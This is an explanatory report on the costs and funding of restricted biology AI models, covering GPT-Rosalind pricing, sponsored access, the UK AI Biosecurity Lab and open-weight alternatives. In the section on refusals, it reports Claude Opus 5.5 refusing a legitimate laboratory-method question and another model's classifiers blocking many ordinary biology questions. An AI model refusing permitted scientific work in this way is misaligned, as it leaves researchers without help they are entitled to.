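OpenAI began charging published prices for GPT-Rosalind on 5 October 2026. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed the starting rate as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 at a higher price at the end of October, although some business customers get it at a promotional rate until at least 31 December, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card*.

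| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | $5 | $25 |
| GPT-6 Astra (public) | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-Rosalind-6, promotional rate | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-Rosalind-6, through the API | $15 | $75 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | $20 | $100 |

Through its API, which lets customers' own software call the model, OpenAI charges 50% more for GPT-Rosalind-6 than for Astra, though the two have the same weights. The premium may fund vetting and monitoring, or may reflect what drug companies are willing to pay. Either way, it could support a shared-weights variant. At $25 extra per million output tokens, an organisation would cover its $75,000 share with about 16 jobs the size of the mouse-brain analysis.

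OpenAI's customer list shows demand for a restricted biology model. Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific were among the first customers, and WashU IT, Washington University's computing department, set up a dedicated workspace to give its researchers access. But much of this demand is for help that a narrow hazard filter would not affect. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* recommends the model mainly to bioinformaticians, computational biologists and people in early drug discovery. It describes a "Discovery" level of access for everyday work such as reading the literature and analysing data, and a "Research" level, which requires a further review, for frontier biology. Only some Research users would need knowledge that a filter had removed.

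The rules also limit revenue from the model. Approved organisations may use it only for internal work and can't build it into products for their customers. A specialist line under the same rules would have to recover its costs from the approved organisations.

### Free access and public money

Some of the people with the strongest claim to a restricted model pay nothing for it. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free API use to accepted projects in areas such as disease surveillance, epidemic modelling and countermeasure development. Universities, non-profits, government-affiliated teams and smaller companies anywhere in the world can apply, and OpenAI prioritises projects that plan to share their results.

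On 15 October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* also announced sponsored access for university groups. An approved laboratory gets up to 30 ChatGPT Business seats for up to 12 months, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026). The plan covers only laboratories at American universities and does not include API access, so a group that wants to connect the model to its own software has to get access another way.

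The largest package is British. In October 2026 the UK government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit organisation that will work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints the government's description, lists the contributions:

- The government provides £100 million.
- OpenAI provides £100 million in compute and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models.
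- Anthropic provides up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

The government also hopes to attract philanthropic money. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* converts the government's share to $134 million, which is between a fifth and a half of the cost of one pretraining run at Grok 4's scale. At the same exchange rate, all three contributions total about $400 million, roughly the cost of one such run. None of this money was meant to train a frontier model, and most of the company share is not cash. The comparison shows only that a national programme in this field is similar in size to a single training run.

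Governments do spend larger sums on biosecurity. The UK government put £1 billion into a National Biosecurity Centre in Surrey, about $1.3 billion, which would fund the duplicate line in the table for a year and a half (*Greater security delivered for the British people with record billion-pound investment*, 2025). But the laboratory buildings will last for decades, while a specialist model needs replacing within a year. In the United States, by contrast, the 2027 budget request would cut $356 million from the agency responsible for preparedness, though it spares work on medical countermeasures, Buntz reports.

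### Where professionals go after a refusal

A specialist line would also have to compete with models that anyone can use without permission. In September 2026 the researcher Bede Constantinides and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick informally compared several of these models. Constantinides described the test in *Asking open models about molecular biology*, on the personal site bede.im (2026).

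Quick asked each model to research how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells in a patient's sample. Laboratories use this method to remove human DNA so that any microbial DNA is easier to find. The models could search for and read papers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while every other model wrote a report, which Quick graded.

| Model | Effort setting | Grade | Cost |
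| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | maximum | 85% | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | maximum | 85% | $0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | high | 75% | $2.15 |
| Kimi K3 | high | 75% | $0.61 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 60% | $0.04 |

Two other open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 70–75%. The whole comparison cost $4.59.

The test used one question and one grader, who had also written the question, and it is unclear from the site whether he knew which model wrote which report. The open-weight models that beat Opus 5 ran at their maximum effort, while Opus 5 did not. At the same "high" setting, Kimi K3 tied with Opus 5 and DeepSeek did worse. Still, the test shows that a researcher whose first-choice model refuses a legitimate question can get a good answer elsewhere for a few cents.

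It is not evidence about hazard filtering. Opus 5.5 refused because its safeguards flagged the session, and its predecessor answered the same question well.

Developers can also relieve much of this frustration without new training runs. Hindustan Times reports that Claude Fable 5 launched with classifiers that blocked many ordinary biology questions. An update in August cut those false blocks by about 85%, and in September Anthropic gave vetted life scientists more access. Complaints about refusals are therefore a poor measure of demand for an unfiltered model, since a better classifier would satisfy many of the people complaining.

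The developer of a specialist line can't charge laboratories much for knowledge they can download in open-weight models. If the developers of those models also began to filter, approved users would lose this cheap alternative, and demand for the specialist line would be much stronger.

### A public bill or a subsidy?

There are two arguments for public funding. First, if a vaccine team uses the model to stop an outbreak early, most of the benefit goes to people who never paid for the model, so the team's budget understates what the work is worth. Second, serving one more laboratory costs little once the model exists, but a price that recovers $835 million from 200 customers shuts out small laboratories. A government, or several allied governments together, could pay the fixed costs and charge laboratories for what they use.

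Public funding could also make access more dependable. OpenAI's academic seats last up to a year, its promotional price is temporary, and the company decides which biodefence projects to sponsor. A public health agency that builds its outbreak response around a model would want a contract that preserves its access even if the company's priorities change.

A funder could instead spend the same money on access to existing models. Under the assumptions in the table, $835 million would pay for the shared-weights variant and leave $820 million, or $4.1 million of free use for each of the 200 organisations. Laboratories could move to each new model as it came out instead of waiting for a specialist upgrade. The funder could also spend part of the money on experiments and staff, which a better model does not replace. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* puts trusted access for defenders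 first among its five priorities, though OpenAI would be paid for much of that access.

Credits also cost a company less than their face value. At Anthropic's ratio of serving costs to revenue, £100 million of credits would cost about £15 million to honour, or more if the company had to turn away paying customers to free the chips. Cash for a training run costs the company the full amount, which helps explain why companies offer credits.

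But if a developer filtered its public line, subsidised access to it would not supply the missing knowledge, and a funder would have to pay for some further training. The cheapest separate model in this comparison, a 10% branch that reuses most of the public model's post-training, would cost about $115 million a year, slightly less than the British government's contribution to its new lab.
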